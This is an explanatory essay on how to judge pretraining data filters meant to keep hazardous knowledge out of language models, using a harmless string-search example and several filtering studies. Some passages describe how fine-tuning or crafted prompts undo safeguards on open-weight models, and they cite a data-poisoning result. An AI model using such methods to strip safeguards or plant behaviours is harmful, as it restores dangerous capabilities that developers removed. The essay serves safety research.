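# Recall versus derivation: how to judge a training-data filter when the model still gives the answer

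## What a training-data filter does, and the range from recall to derivation

A pretraining data filter removes documents or words on a chosen subject from the text on which a developer first trains an AI model. One use is to keep language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from learning hazardous information, such as information that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model cannot repeat what was never in its training text. However, an auditor testing a filtered model may still find it giving an answer that the developer meant to remove, either because some text got past the filter or because the model worked the answer out.

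Whether that finding shows that the filter failed depends largely on how the model got the answer. People who agree on how it got the answer can still disagree about what counts as failure.

### How a filter works

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model is given an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and has to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each error, the training process slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model acquires its knowledge of subjects such as history or programming as a by-product of better prediction, not from facts entered one by one. A shorter stage, post-training, then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

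The filter runs before pretraining starts. It needs a filter target, which is a written statement of what to remove, and a way of recognising the target among hundreds of millions of documents that takes little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter whose target was biology knowledge that stands in for knowledge of biological threats. The team had a language model draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then checked every training document against the list. The filter kept the documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, and dropped the rest. For the last stretch of training, the team also tried a milder version, in which a classifier (a small model trained on labelled examples) gave each flagged document a probability of being on target, and the filter dropped only documents above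 a threshold. This lowered the share of documents removed at this stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

Lowering a filter's threshold removes more of the target material but also more harmless text, and raising it leaves more target material in the training data. Target material that stays in despite the filter is called a leak. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried thresholds that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, aiming for models that were ignorant of medicine but competent in biology. They found that removing single tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, while harming biology less. A document that is almost entirely about a permitted subject can still contain target material in one paragraph. As one reason for filtering below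 the document level, they cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that picked up basic French although it was trained on English documents, some of which quoted a little French.

Developers filter training data so that certain knowledge never enters a model's parameters and would have to come from somewhere else. Later safeguards leave the knowledge in the parameters, whether they train the model to refuse or use classifiers to screen questions and answers. Rathi and Radford point out that users can get at this knowledge with crafted prompts or with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain without a developer screening anything. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people could consistently undo earlier safeguards on such models within several hundred steps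 of fine-tuning.

Nobody proposes the filter as the only safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues argue for several layers, and they combined their filter with circuit-breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. The developers of the language model Beam also used both filtering and safety post-training, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Their filter targeted sexual content and personal data, and they left detection of individual harms to future versions, so a developer that says it filters its training data may not be filtering out hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account in such developers' publications of what they had removed, how much of it, or how they had checked the result. An outside auditor may therefore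 have to start by asking what the filter targets.

### One algorithm, five ways to arrive at it

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer wants a model not to know the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, a standard method for finding a short string of characters (the pattern) inside a long text.

The obvious way to search for a pattern is to line it up with the start of the text and compare character by character, moving the pattern one place to the right and starting again at the first mismatch. This is usually fast enough, but it wastes comparisons on repetitive text. For example, finding seven a's followed by a b in a text of fourteen a's followed by a b takes 64 comparisons, eight at each of eight positions.

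Knuth, Morris and Pratt (1977), in *Fast Pattern Matching in Strings*, removed the waste by using the fact that the characters matched before a mismatch are the beginning of the pattern, so the program already has them. Suppose the first seven letters of their pattern abcabcacab match and the eighth fails. The matched text ends in abca, and the pattern begins with abca, so the program can slide the pattern three places to the right and resume comparing at the pattern's fifth letter. The length of the slide depends only on the pattern, so the program can work out a table of slides beforehand by matching the pattern against a copy of itself in the same way. Scanning a text of *n* characters then takes at most 2*n* steps (30 in the case of the a's), and building the table takes a number of steps proportional to the pattern's length *m*. The obvious method can take on the order of *m* times *n*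 steps.

Suppose the filter is meant to remove every description and implementation of this algorithm. After training, an auditor asks the model for a search method that never goes back over the text, and the model produces a correct one. That answer could fall at any of five points on the range from recall to derivation.

Verbatim recall is at one end of the range. A code repository contained the algorithm as a function with an uninformative name, the filter missed it because nothing in it matched the keyword list, and the model now prints that function character for character.

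Recall in paraphrase means that the model reproduces an answer that the filter missed, but in different words. For example, the model may take a function that the training text had in C and write it in Python with new variable names, or explain a slide from the training text with its own example. An auditor who searches the training data for the model's exact words will find nothing, even though the answer was there.

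The middle of the range is the case of recalled premises. The filter removed every account of the algorithm, but the training text still contains some mathematics of strings. It defines a border as a piece that both begins and ends a string, as abca does in abcabca, and it gives an efficient way to list the longest border of every opening stretch of a string. The model recalls all this and the obvious search. It infers only that the longest border determines the length of the slide, a short step that the training text never stated.

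The next point on the range is analogy from a similar case. In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a method for searching a text for many words at once, using links that show where to continue after a mismatch. Knuth and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of their own idea, which Aho and Corasick had found independently. A filter that looks for the names Knuth, Morris and Pratt could easily leave the 1975 method in the training data. A model that recalls this method and applies it to a list of one word in effect has the removed algorithm.

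The far end of the range is derivation from general principles. Knuth gave a real example from the algorithm's history in *The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm*, an interview recorded in 2006. The computer scientist Stephen Cook had proved that if a certain very limited kind of computer can solve a problem, however slowly, an ordinary computer can solve it fast. Knuth had such a problem, recognising strings made up of one palindrome after another, but could not think of a fast program for it. He spent an afternoon, and perhaps the evening, working through Cook's construction on a blackboard until he saw the trick, then realised it would also work for searching text. James Morris had found the same idea some months earlier and put it into a piece of software, but other people, who did not understand it, took it out. Knuth's derivation required an expert, hours of work and a theorem guaranteeing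 that a fast program existed.

Researchers have asked whether a language model can do the same with this algorithm. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, a position paper without experiments, Yang (2025) proposed removing the algorithm from a model, along with everything from which the model could readily reconstruct it (its "forget-closure"), and then asking the model for the algorithm. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. Training new models without the algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, which is further training that suppresses a subject in a finished model. They then set programming tasks with a time limit tuned to the efficient method, and gave each model 128 attempts. On the string-search task, the models succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts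 before unlearning and in none afterwards.

That zero is harder to interpret than it looks. The models are small and much weaker than the strongest of 2026. Zhao and colleagues also print grading instructions for another algorithm, Dijkstra's, under which a correct statement of the central mechanism counts against the model even if the model presents it as a fresh derivation. If they graded string search by the same rule, the unlearning discouraged derivation as well as recall, and part of the failure may be trained reluctance, which a filter would not cause.

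### Stored premises and supplied premises

Recall and derivation describe what the model did with its premises, not where the premises came from, and an audit can easily confuse the two. The premises may have been stored in the parameters during training, or they may be in the prompt because a user typed them or a search tool fetched them. If a user pastes in the 1977 paper and the model restates it in Python, the output looks exactly like recall in paraphrase but is no evidence of a leak. If a user explains borders and asks what they might be good for in a text search, the model draws the last inference from premises it may never have stored.

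An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how much the source of the premises can matter. They repeated the string-search task with two levels of hint. Without hints, no model succeeded. With a general hint about the approach, success rates ranged from 0% to 16%, depending on the model, and with a step-by-step description in plain language they ranged from 31% to 86%. Each model's parameters stayed the same, and only the supplied premises changed. The step-by-step description leaves hardly anything to derive, so success at that level mostly measures whether the model can turn a description into working code.

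O'Brien and colleagues tested the same distinction on real filtered models. From the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, they generated multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. The filter had kept facts out of the parameters without harming the models' ability to use a text that contains them, and no filter on pretraining data could be expected to harm that ability. They add that where a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person can usually find it too, so the model contributes little. An auditor therefore learns almost nothing about the filter from an answer the model gives with a search tool switched on.

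### How researchers have divided the ground

Published definitions divide this range differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for people who evaluate models, distinguishes three ways of getting an answer right. Memorization is the ability to reproduce a token sequence from the training data almost exactly, and it typically fails when the question is reworded more than slightly. Comprehension is a learned association between facts that survives paraphrase. Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. The paper calls it a search because both the choice of each next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps produced.

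This split fits the two ends of the range but is vague about the middle. Verbatim recall is memorization, and Knuth's afternoon at the blackboard was reasoning. Comprehension covers recall in paraphrase, but it might also cover a quick analogy from the Aho-Corasick method, if the association between the two is strong enough. The guide also classifies only how a model reaches an answer, whereas someone auditing a filter needs to know about the training data too. A model might search step by step and reach an algorithm that a leaked page also contained. That is reasoning by the guide's definition, but it isn't the kind of derivation that shows the filter worked, because the answer was in the training data.

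Nwadike and colleagues point out that how a model solves a problem can depend on how many similar ones it has seen. After three school mathematics problems of one kind, a model may still have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. The same should hold for string problems. If a filter removes the algorithm but leaves in thousands of solved exercises that use border tables, the model barely has to infer the last step.

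An older scheme dealt only with exact reproduction. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and collected the passages for which the first 32 tokens prompted a model to produce the next 32 exactly. They called a passage recited if the training text held at least six copies of it, reconstructed if it followed a simple template such as a rising sequence of numbers, and recollected otherwise. The recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 11.34% in the largest, with 12 billion. Taken at face value, this suggests that larger models retain text from very few copies, which is a problem for filters because they may miss a few copies.

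Later work casts doubt on this reading. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) examined attention weights, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it produces the next one. They trained image-recognition networks to tell the 2024 categories apart from these weights alone. The lowest category score was 64.7 out of 100, and the networks had most difficulty with the recollected passages. With a simpler scheme of guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages, the lowest score was 89.0. Three categories are easier to separate than four, but the simpler scheme still scored higher after they corrected for that. Many seemingly memorized passages turned out to be guessed, meaning that the beginning of the passage largely determines how it continues. They conclude that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

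The two studies disagree about rare text, but they agree that, as Prashanth and colleagues put it, a model can reproduce a sufficiently predictable passage perfectly even if the passage was never in its training data. Once the table of slides exists, there are only so many sensible ways to write the search loop, so a model might well produce the same few lines as a textbook that the filter had removed. An auditor therefore can't treat even a word-for-word match on its own as proof of a leak.

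### Why the points shade into each other

The five points lie on a continuous range, as the case of recalled premises shows best. Suppose the training text gains four sentences, one at a time: strings have borders; a program can list the borders quickly; borders are useful in searching; the longest border determines how far the pattern slides. A model that produces the algorithm has derived most of it if the data contains only the first sentence, and has recalled it if the data contains all four, but no single added sentence marks the change from derivation to recall.

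A single answer can also mix recall and derivation. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the steps that OLMo 2, a model with openly available training data, writes out before its answer. For each token, the paper measured how closely the model's ranking of candidate tokens followed their frequency in the training text, given the surrounding words. In one example, the model was counting how often a fruit occurred in a list and wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The number was wrong, but "appearing 5" is a common sequence in the training text, which suggests that the model recalled the phrase instead of completing the count. These measurements are correlations and do not prove what caused any given token, but they are consistent with recall and inference alternating within one answer. A model could similarly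 remember how to build the border table, infer the search loop, and quote the running time from memory.

How easily a model reaches stored knowledge can also depend on the cue. In a separate experiment, without any unlearning, Zhao and colleagues blocked models from writing the names of algorithms. On the string-search task, Gemma-4-12B's success rate fell from 89% to 53%, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking's fell only from 100% to 99%. The block removed nothing from either model's parameters. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the knowledge and lack only the usual cue for it, and any method of placing an answer on the range from recall to derivation has to account for that possibility.

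People disagree about which points on the range count as a failure of the filter. On the provenance view, a filter failed only if target material got into the model. On the outcome view, it failed if the model can give the hazardous answer, no matter how it produces it. On the difficulty view, a filter worked to the degree that it made the answer harder to get.

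## First view: the filter failed only if removed material got through

Suppose a developer tries to filter the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm out of a model's training text, but an auditor still gets the model to produce it. On the provenance view, the filter failed only if the training text still contained the algorithm in some form and the model learned it there. The filter failed if, for example, the keyword list missed a function with an uninformative name and the model learned the algorithm from it, but it worked if the text contained only the mathematics of borders and the model derived the algorithm from that.

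The main reason to hold this view is that a filter controls only which documents go into training, not what a model later infers from them. Suppose a developer trains a small model and a large one on the same filtered text, and only the large one works out the algorithm. The difference reflects the models' abilities, not whether the filter worked.

On this view, a failure is also something developers can fix. When an auditor traces an answer to a leaked page, the developer can delete the page, find out why the filter let it pass, and add a term or correct a label before the next training run. If the model derived the answer, there is no such page, and the developer could prevent the answer only by removing its premises (here, some ordinary mathematics of strings), and then perhaps the premises of those. Any filter that removed the model's ability to reason would remove so much text that the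 model would no longer be worth having. If every filter fails once the model is capable enough, calling a filter a failure doesn't help a developer choose which one to use.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the goal of filtering as identifying and removing the documents related to the target. That goal fits the provenance view, although they don't argue for the view in these terms. Their experiment is also good evidence that a filter can succeed by this standard. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since changed his emphasis, as the next section explains.

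### What the filtered models knew

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. About half of the last 50 billion was also web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and examples of following instructions. The models had the same architecture and settings, and differed only in how the team had filtered their text. One was the matched model, which was trained in the same way but without the filter. Without that comparison, a low score could simply mean that the model was weak. Matched models are expensive. A $476,000 computing contract covered the team's pretraining runs, and those models were well below the frontier, so few outside auditors could commission their own.

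The keyword list had 6,178 terms. On a labelled test set it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. The team accepted this so that few target documents would get through. Even the milder version, which used a classifier as a second check, removed a news report about oil prices that mentioned Covid and an encyclopaedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

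The team tested the models on the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test of non-hazardous knowledge that stands in for weapons-related knowledge. They measured general knowledge with tests including MMLU, which covers a broad range of school and university subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score 25% on every row.

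| Test | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, plus classifier in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, 405 questions open to shortcuts | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP biology, the other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP biology, completion version (1,076 questions) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

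The filters did little harm to general knowledge. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% across MMLU and three other general tests, compared with 55.5% for the model with the stricter filter and 57.9% for the one with the milder filter. Both filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on WMDP, and they scored about at chance on its completion version.

A low score alone doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, so the team also fine-tuned the models on the target papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. If the models still had the knowledge but weren't using it, a little of this training should have brought it back. With this training, an unfiltered model that the team had treated with circuit-breaking soon regained its original scores. The filtered models improved too, but at the end they still scored below the unfiltered model.

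The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text. I consider this the more informative test of whether any removed material got through the filter.

Since that text was unrelated to the target, any rise in the WMDP score had to come from knowledge already in the parameters. The circuit-broken model's score rose quickly, and the filtered models' scores did not change. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes part of this reasoning. How fast these same models relearn can depend on how their parameters are represented, as well as on what the filter removed, so slow relearning alone is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

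On the open-book questions, which included the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues summarize this as a negative result, because a filter gives no protection against a user who already has the text. The provenance view does not count it as a failure, because the answer came from the prompt.

### A test that models could pass without the knowledge

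The two filtered models scored about 40% on the full test, 15 points better than guessing. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no biology, scores 46%. An auditor who had seen only the first row of the table would probably have reported that target knowledge had got through the filter.

People who write multiple-choice questions tend to put more care into the right answer than into the wrong ones. A question about a string-searching algorithm might offer three vague options and one long, precise option about the longest border. A reader who had never heard of the algorithm could guess the right one.

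The team repaired the test in two ways. They first gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. These models picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. With independent random guesses, all three would have been right on about 20. The team set those 405 questions aside, leaving a stricter subset of 868.

The other repair was a completion version of the test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. The more strictly filtered model scored 15 points above chance on the full test, 10 points above chance on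 the stricter subset, and no better than chance on the completion version.

Neither repair is perfect. The filtered models did 17 to 24 points worse than the unfiltered model on the 405 questions that supposedly needed no knowledge, so those questions must have tested some. The three models that picked them out had presumably learned plenty of biology, and someone who knows a subject can often spot the one true statement in a list without seeing the question. On the stricter subset, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance, which could come from other shortcuts, permitted biology or leaks. The completion scores suggest that most of this margin comes from comparing options. But even the unfiltered model scored only 36% on the completion version, so a small leak might not show up there.

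The team also checked for the opposite mistake, reading a low score as ignorance when it had another cause. The filter might have removed so many exam-style documents that the models were unused to the format. To test this, the team gave the unfiltered model and the milder-filtered one extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened with the keyword list. Both gained about 2 points on the stricter subset, so the gap of about 10 points between them remained.

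### How target material gets through

Most leaks start when the filter mislabels a target document as harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that such errors are hard to avoid, because good labels are expensive at the scale of a training corpus and many ideas have both harmful and beneficial uses.

Even a good filter can leave many target documents in a large corpus. If the keyword list's 98% catch rate held for the whole training corpus, a corpus with a million target documents would keep nearly 20,000 of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the rate on the corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. How much gets through also depends heavily on the filter's threshold. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a web corpus. The threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms would have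 left in 15% of the medical documents. They chose a stricter threshold that removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, a small rise in the error rate made an accurate filter much less effective, and further errors mattered less and less. Shilov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simpler setting, where they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models became much better at predicting Spanish text when even a little Spanish got past the filter.

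Shilov and colleagues argue that leaks will matter more as models improve, because larger models learn more from each example. A leak rate that was harmless for one generation of models could then be too high for the next. As indirect evidence, they cite *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which reports that about 250 malicious documents compromised models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. But attackers write such documents to plant one specific behaviour, and a stray page about an algorithm isn't written for that purpose.

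By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as small models grew, up to their largest at 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, and that sufficiently capable models might learn a subject from the few samples a filter misses. Nobody in these studies tested that at the scale of the strongest models of 2026, so an auditor would be safer assuming that a handful of leaked documents could be enough for a model to learn the subject.

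If "failed" means that any target material got through, every large filter has failed. The provenance view is more useful when an auditor applies it to one answer at a time and asks whether leaked material supplied that answer.

### Keeping a leak out of the finished model

Shilov and colleagues also tested a method that tolerates some mislabelling, which they call selective gradient masking. It sets aside a small part of the network for the target subject. In the Spanish experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats documents in three ways:

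- A document labelled as Spanish may change only the part set aside.
- For a sample of documents that are confidently English, the part set aside is switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- All other documents, including any Spanish that the labels missed, train the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets every parameter in the reserved part to zero. This also removes most of what the model learned from Spanish text that wasn't labelled as Spanish, because once the reserved part has specialised in Spanish, such text mostly changes that part too.

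To measure how much got through, the team estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the finished model did. In one run, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total. The finished model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of what the labels had missed. That share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With a plain filter, the share is 100% by definition.

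In a more realistic test, the team tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The masked model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Masking reduced computing efficiency on general subjects by about 5%. These models are tiny by current standards, and the team measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions. Still, the method shows why people who hold the provenance view have to check what got into the model, since the target text was in the training data all along and little of it reached the finished model.

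### A precedent in copyright law

Courts have long had to decide whether someone copied a work or arrived at it independently. This is the closest human precedent for the provenance view, though the comparison does not come from research on filters.

Under United States copyright law, a person who creates the same work as someone else without copying it has not infringed. In 1936 Judge Learned Hand wrote that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew, that person would be its author and could hold a copyright in it. The Supreme Court made the same point in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) with two poets who, unknown to each other, write identical poems. Direct proof of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work together with the similarity between the two works. An auditor who finds a matching answer has evidence of similarity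 but not of access, which would require finding the answer in the training data.

Software companies turned this rule into a method called clean-room engineering. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a replacement for the start-up software of IBM's personal computer. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and described what it did. A programmer who had not seen IBM's code then wrote a new program from that description. Any resemblance between the two programs should then come from the task, not from copying.

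A court accepted similar evidence in *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a dispute over the low-level code inside a processor. NEC had an engineer without access to Intel's code write his own version. His code resembled Intel's in many of the places where NEC's disputed code did, which suggested that the hardware left programmers little choice. A developer could make the same argument with a model trained on text known to be free of leaks. If that model also produces the removed algorithm in much the same words, the match in the audited model is weak evidence of a leak.

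Copying can break the law even if the copier has forgotten the source. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had copied the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", although it accepted that he had done so subconsciously. Recall in paraphrase is a reasonable parallel, since a leaked answer is still a leak when the model restates it in new words and gives no sign of its source.

The copyright precedent has a serious weakness, however. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but lets others use the idea, so the wrong lies in the copying. With hazardous knowledge, the danger lies in the idea, whoever wrote it down. Patent law, which does protect inventions, generally does not excuse someone who independently reinvents a patented device. Copyright therefore shows that judging by provenance is workable and can be fair, but not that provenance is the right test when the answer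 itself does the harm.

### Where the removed material ends

The main objection to the provenance view is that "removed material" has no clear boundary. The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm rests on the mathematics of borders, and the Aho-Corasick method contains nearly the whole idea. If these count as removed material, almost any derivation starts from something that got through the filter. If they don't, a developer can make a filter count as successful by describing its target narrowly. Yang's forget-closure adds everything from which a model could readily reconstruct the answer, but this doesn't fix the boundary, because what a model can readily reconstruct depends on how capable it is.

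This problem arises in the filter studies. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but they want to remove text that makes the model better at medicine. Some text does that without containing medical knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without biology articles still knew more biology than the one whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The first model had evidently learned some biology from articles in those neighbouring fields.

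Defenders of the view can reply that the edge doesn't have to be natural, as long as someone writes it down before training. Glarou and Jaggi's target, a good harmless example, counts as medical any document whose subject is, for instance, symptoms and treatments, human anatomy, medical devices or medical genetics. It also lists what is not medical, including cosmetic surgery, psychiatry, epidemiology, healthcare policy, and biochemistry without a medical subject. Every prompt to the language model that labelled their documents included both lists and an instruction to judge a document by its subject, not its vocabulary. Under this target, an epidemiology page left in the training data is not a leak. If the trained model works out a fact about treatment from that page and some permitted biochemistry, it has derived the fact.

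A written target still leaves borderline cases. On 300 documents that Glarou and Jaggi labelled by hand, the language model's labels scored 0.89 on a scale that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but it means that different readers would classify some documents differently. O'Brien and colleagues had no written definition of what a model may and may not know. They used the WMDP test as their target and acknowledged that they had set aside the harder question of boundaries. An auditor of their models would have to infer the boundary from the test questions and the papers behind them.

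The reply also gives whoever defines the target a lot of control over whether the filter counts as a success. A developer could name only the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, remove every trace of it, and leave the Aho-Corasick method in the data. The model would then need only one short step to produce the algorithm, yet the filter would still be a success under the provenance view. A narrow target makes success easy by this standard, but how broad the target should be is a separate question, discussed later.

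## Second view: the filter failed if the model gives the answer at all

People who hold the outcome view think the purpose of filtering is to keep an answer away from users, so a filter has failed if the model gives the answer, however it arrives at it. They therefore reject the provenance view's verdict that a filter with a narrow target can succeed even though the released model writes out the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm for anyone who asks.

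The argument for this view is that the source of an answer makes no difference to the user. Someone who asks for a fast string search gets working code whether the model remembered it from a leaked file or worked it out from the mathematics of borders. If the code were dangerous, it would be equally dangerous either way. The people who decide on release need to know what users will be able to do with the model, and they can't learn that from a finding that the training data was clean.

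The outcome is also easier to check. An auditor can question a model without seeing its training data, but tracing an answer to its source requires that data, which few developers publish.

### Whatever people worked out once

The other main argument for the outcome view is that a good enough model could in principle work out hazardous knowledge from what a filter leaves in place, because the first people to discover that knowledge couldn't have read it anywhere either. One participant in a public discussion of filtering in early 2026 made this argument and concluded that safety would then depend on the model declining to help.

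When O'Brien and colleagues announced their filtering results in 2025, a reader raised a related objection: a model would reconstruct a removed idea using the same abilities that make it useful for everything else, so a developer can't prevent the reconstruction and keep the model useful. The reader asked whether the team had tried describing what they wanted instead of naming it. For string search, that would mean asking for a method that never goes back over the text, without mentioning Knuth, Morris or Pratt.

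Someone who asks for a removed answer also tells the model that an answer exists, which is useful for finding it. Knuth, for example, kept working at the blackboard because Cook's theorem guaranteed that a fast program existed.

But the argument is much stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. The string-search algorithm follows from mathematics, so a model could in principle derive it by reasoning alone. Suppose the filter removed the results of a trial showing which of twenty apple varieties keeps longest in a cold cellar. People learned that by storing apples. A model without the results would have to find them in some other text, infer them from related measurements, or get someone to run the trial again. Much practical knowledge is like this, so even if people once discovered something, reasoning alone may not have been enough.

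### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They tried to filter out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and judged the filter by how well the finished models answered questions, which is the kind of measurement the outcome view requires.

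They first compared several ways of recognising target documents. The one that used the least compute counted names from a list of sensitive terms. One of those that used the most gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written description of what to flag. Another used a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples. No labelled test documents existed, so the team had a language model write harmful ones by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. On the combined scale for missed documents and false alarms, the large model scored 0.96 and the small one 0.94. Running the large model over the whole training corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scanned it with the small one.

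The team also tried using the large model to check what the small one had flagged. Based on the test scores, this should have helped, but models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons-related questions than models trained without a filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the invented ones in the test, and that a written description may not capture what makes a document harmful as well as labelled examples do. The team settled on the small classifier alone. For an auditor, this means that a classifier's accuracy on sample documents can be a poor guide to what the model learns.

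They then trained models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered model's data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. The filter caused no significant drop on the tests of general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose, although the mathematics results were noisy.

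Anthropic described this as a 33% reduction, which is surprising for a fall of 2.9 points. The figure comes from measuring each score from the 25% that a model would get by guessing among four options:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's margin over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. Dividing the raw scores would count lucky guesses as knowledge and give a reduction of only 9%. If each model guesses at random among the four options whenever it doesn't have the answer, a score of 33.7% means that the unfiltered model had about 11.6% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means that the filtered model had about 7.7%.

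Subtracting the 25% also makes the result less precise. If the two scores were at opposite ends of their margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The choice of baseline matters too, because shortcuts such as choosing the longest option can score above 25%. If shortcuts accounted for, say, 3 points of each model's score, the part due to knowledge would have fallen from 5.7 points to 2.8, or by about half.

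On the outcome view, the filter failed, since most of the measured ability survived it. That is a fair reading of the number, but the experiment is weak evidence for either side. The unfiltered model scored so low that even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only 8.7 points. The team describe the models only as medium-sized, and they left it to future work to measure how much of the lost ability fine-tuning or text in the prompt would restore.

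### Why Anthropic relied on other safeguards

In a public post that people were discussing by January 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had not adopted filtering as its solution to chemical and biological misuse. He granted that filtering has an advantage that other safeguards lack. A model with little knowledge of a dangerous subject can't help much, even when a user gets past its refusals or a thief steals its parameters.

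According to Wei, filters that removed only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had fairly small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters had mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thought this would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He wasn't convinced that the lower risk justified that loss.

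Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering data of that kind, but found that it did not give enough assurance. The company preferred Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. Developers can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them. Wei did not rule out filtering for other threats, particularly where the information has few good uses.

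Wei's whole argument is about outcomes. He objects that the models could still help with the subject after filtering, and could help even more once they were able to look things up. He doesn't claim that the filters let target documents through.

O'Brien replied that reports from inside companies are useful but that this one left out too much for readers to change their minds either way. He wanted to know how much harmless knowledge in neighbouring fields the filters had cost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had tried to restore it with further training on safe data. He also asked:

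- whether the filter was a simple list of terms or had several stages;
- whether the company had replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones, which in his own project had prevented most of the damage to permitted biology;
- whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks that experts had designed;
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments at all, or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

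These questions are reasonable because the answers could change the conclusion. For example, if the broad filters damaged useful science because nobody replaced the missing documents, the damage Wei described might be avoidable.

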